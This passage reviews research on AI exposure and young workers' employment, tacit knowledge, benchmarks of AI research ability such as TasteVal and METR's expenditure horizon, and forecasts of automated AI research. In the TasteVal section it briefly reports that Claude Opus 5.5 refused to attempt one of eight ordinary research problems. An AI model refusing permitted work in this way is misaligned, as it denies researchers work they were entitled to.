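Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

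Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample grew too, so AI hasn't caused general job losses. Firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, but young workers weren't leaving those jobs any faster than other jobs.

Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether people hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with about 10% lower employment for 22- to 25-year-olds, 4% lower for those aged 26 to 30, and almost no difference for those over 50.

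This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything else that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After an adjustment for each occupation's share of graduates, the difference was 9 points. In a second sample it was 6 points, which could easily be chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be how AI affects these jobs, because models are good at what colleges teach. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure.

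The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. Since mid-2020, young people's employment in them has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 came after November 2022, when relative employment was already back at its earlier level, so a return to normal can't explain them.

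Critics have also blamed rising interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In their later data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the 18-point difference.

A harder objection to answer is that government data show a much smaller gap. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, so it may exaggerate the national gap.

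Other researchers found little sign of harm. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 hadn't risen significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports a similar conclusion from Statistics Canada.

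These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll data. If a graduate can't get a job as a junior programmer and becomes a sales assistant instead, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. But if AI had already closed off a large share of graduate jobs with nothing to replace them, unemployment would probably have risen.

### Does tacit knowledge protect experienced workers?

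Tacit knowledge is what people learn through practice and find hard to write down, such as how to tell when a client's polite email means the client is about to leave. Codified knowledge is what textbooks and manuals contain. Models train on text, so they should be better at codified knowledge than at tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is also most of what a new graduate has.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by scoring occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score depends mainly on the formal education a job requires, and the tacit score on the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen add that experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely more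 on tacit knowledge.

The second result is stronger because it holds after adjusting for the share of graduates, while the codified result becomes too weak to distinguish from chance. But both scores describe occupations rather than people, so they can't show that the workers who kept their jobs were the ones with the most tacit knowledge.

Experienced workers may also be protected by firms' hiring habits rather than by what they know. American firms have been hiring and dismissing few people, which mostly hurts those who don't yet have a job. An experienced accountant could be safe simply because not hiring is easier than firing. That would explain why beginners in general are struggling, but it is less clear why beginners in exposed occupations would fare so much worse than other beginners.

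If tacit knowledge protects experienced workers, it does so because machines lack the data to learn it, and that could change. Recordings of people at work, such as those Forethought describes, could capture knowledge that nobody has written down. A model might learn to recognise an email from a client who is about to leave by training on 10,000 client emails and what each client did next. Firms may also run short of tacit knowledge if today's beginners don't get the chance to acquire it over the next ten years.

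### Can AI systems do the research that would close the gap?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one of the skills this would take, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight research problems on subjects such as choosing training text and pretraining language models. The AI being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI, the same in every test, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher keeps proposing experiments until it has used 40 hours on one specialised chip or five days have passed.

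Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions. At least two tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given result divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of computing time and the model used 20, the score is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out of every score hardly changed the result. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled about every three months since.

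This is a kind of sample efficiency, with experiments as the data. A model that reaches the same result in half the experimental time has learned more from each hour of experiments. So a machine that needed trillions of words to learn language can still learn more efficiently than an expert when its training already covers the field well.

The results are less dramatic when measured by the quality of the final solution. That measure has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The problems also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts had not had the scoring method hidden from them.

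Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

### Would closing the gap take a new idea?

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system sort 540 of the models' solutions by originality. Most adjusted a known method or combined several, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature. A check of about 1,600 experiments from the best runs also found no new components.

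How much this matters depends on whether Knoche or Byrnes is right. If familiar methods could close most of the gap, as Knoche argues, adjusting and combining them could be enough. Slowrun entrants made their early gains that way. If Byrnes is right that nobody has found the necessary algorithm, models would have to invent it. TasteVal can't show that they can't, because the human experts didn't invent anything in their 40 hours either.

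TasteVal doesn't test the separate skill of choosing which problem to work on. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Experts can be wrong, but a company that let such a model choose its projects would be taking a risk.

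METR has compared the cost of AI agents and people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. On a smaller budget the agent would achieve more, and on a larger one the person would. METR applied this measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, it estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement.

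Two older models had horizons of zero. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Opus 4.8 reached $3,300, both small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR thinks went into the contest. The agents found most of their improvements early, then kept making small adjustments to settings. The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. Opus 5.5 is also newer than either model. The speedrun rewards fast training rather than learning from little data, so the same measurement on the Slowrun would be better evidence about the gap.

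### Can an inefficient learner find an efficient method?

Patel asks whether AI systems without human-level sample efficiency can solve the remaining research problems, and promises an answer in a later essay. He criticises both people who dismiss the idea that AI could speed up AI research and people who assume that this speed-up will produce something godlike.

His point that nobody can rerun a court case a thousand times also applies to full-sized training runs, which are too expensive to repeat that often. This suggests one reason for doubt, because research at that scale provides only a few results to learn from, and an inefficient learner should do worst when it has so few.

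The obstacle is probably smaller than that. Research on learning from little data is unusually easy to practise, since a Slowrun entry trains on only 100 million tokens and is scored automatically. An inefficient learner could run thousands of such experiments, much as AlphaZero played millions of games. The mathematical proofs of 2026 also showed that inefficient learners can make discoveries. But testing whether a winning Slowrun method also works for the largest models would still take large runs.

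Evidence from inside one company supports the optimists, though outsiders can't check much of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

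The estimate also measures general capability, which can improve just because a company trains its models on more data. The same is true of the pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain analysed.

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly mean that a company would rather have AI researchers and no human ones than the best human researchers and no AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research looks closer than before, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Automated researchers would still need computing power for experiments, and the value of some methods may become clear only in very large training runs.

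At the rate estimated from Patel and Han's data, a thousandfold gap in sample efficiency would take 22 years to close, or 11 if AI doubled the pace of research. Closing it by the end of 2030 would require research to go about five and a half times as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025.
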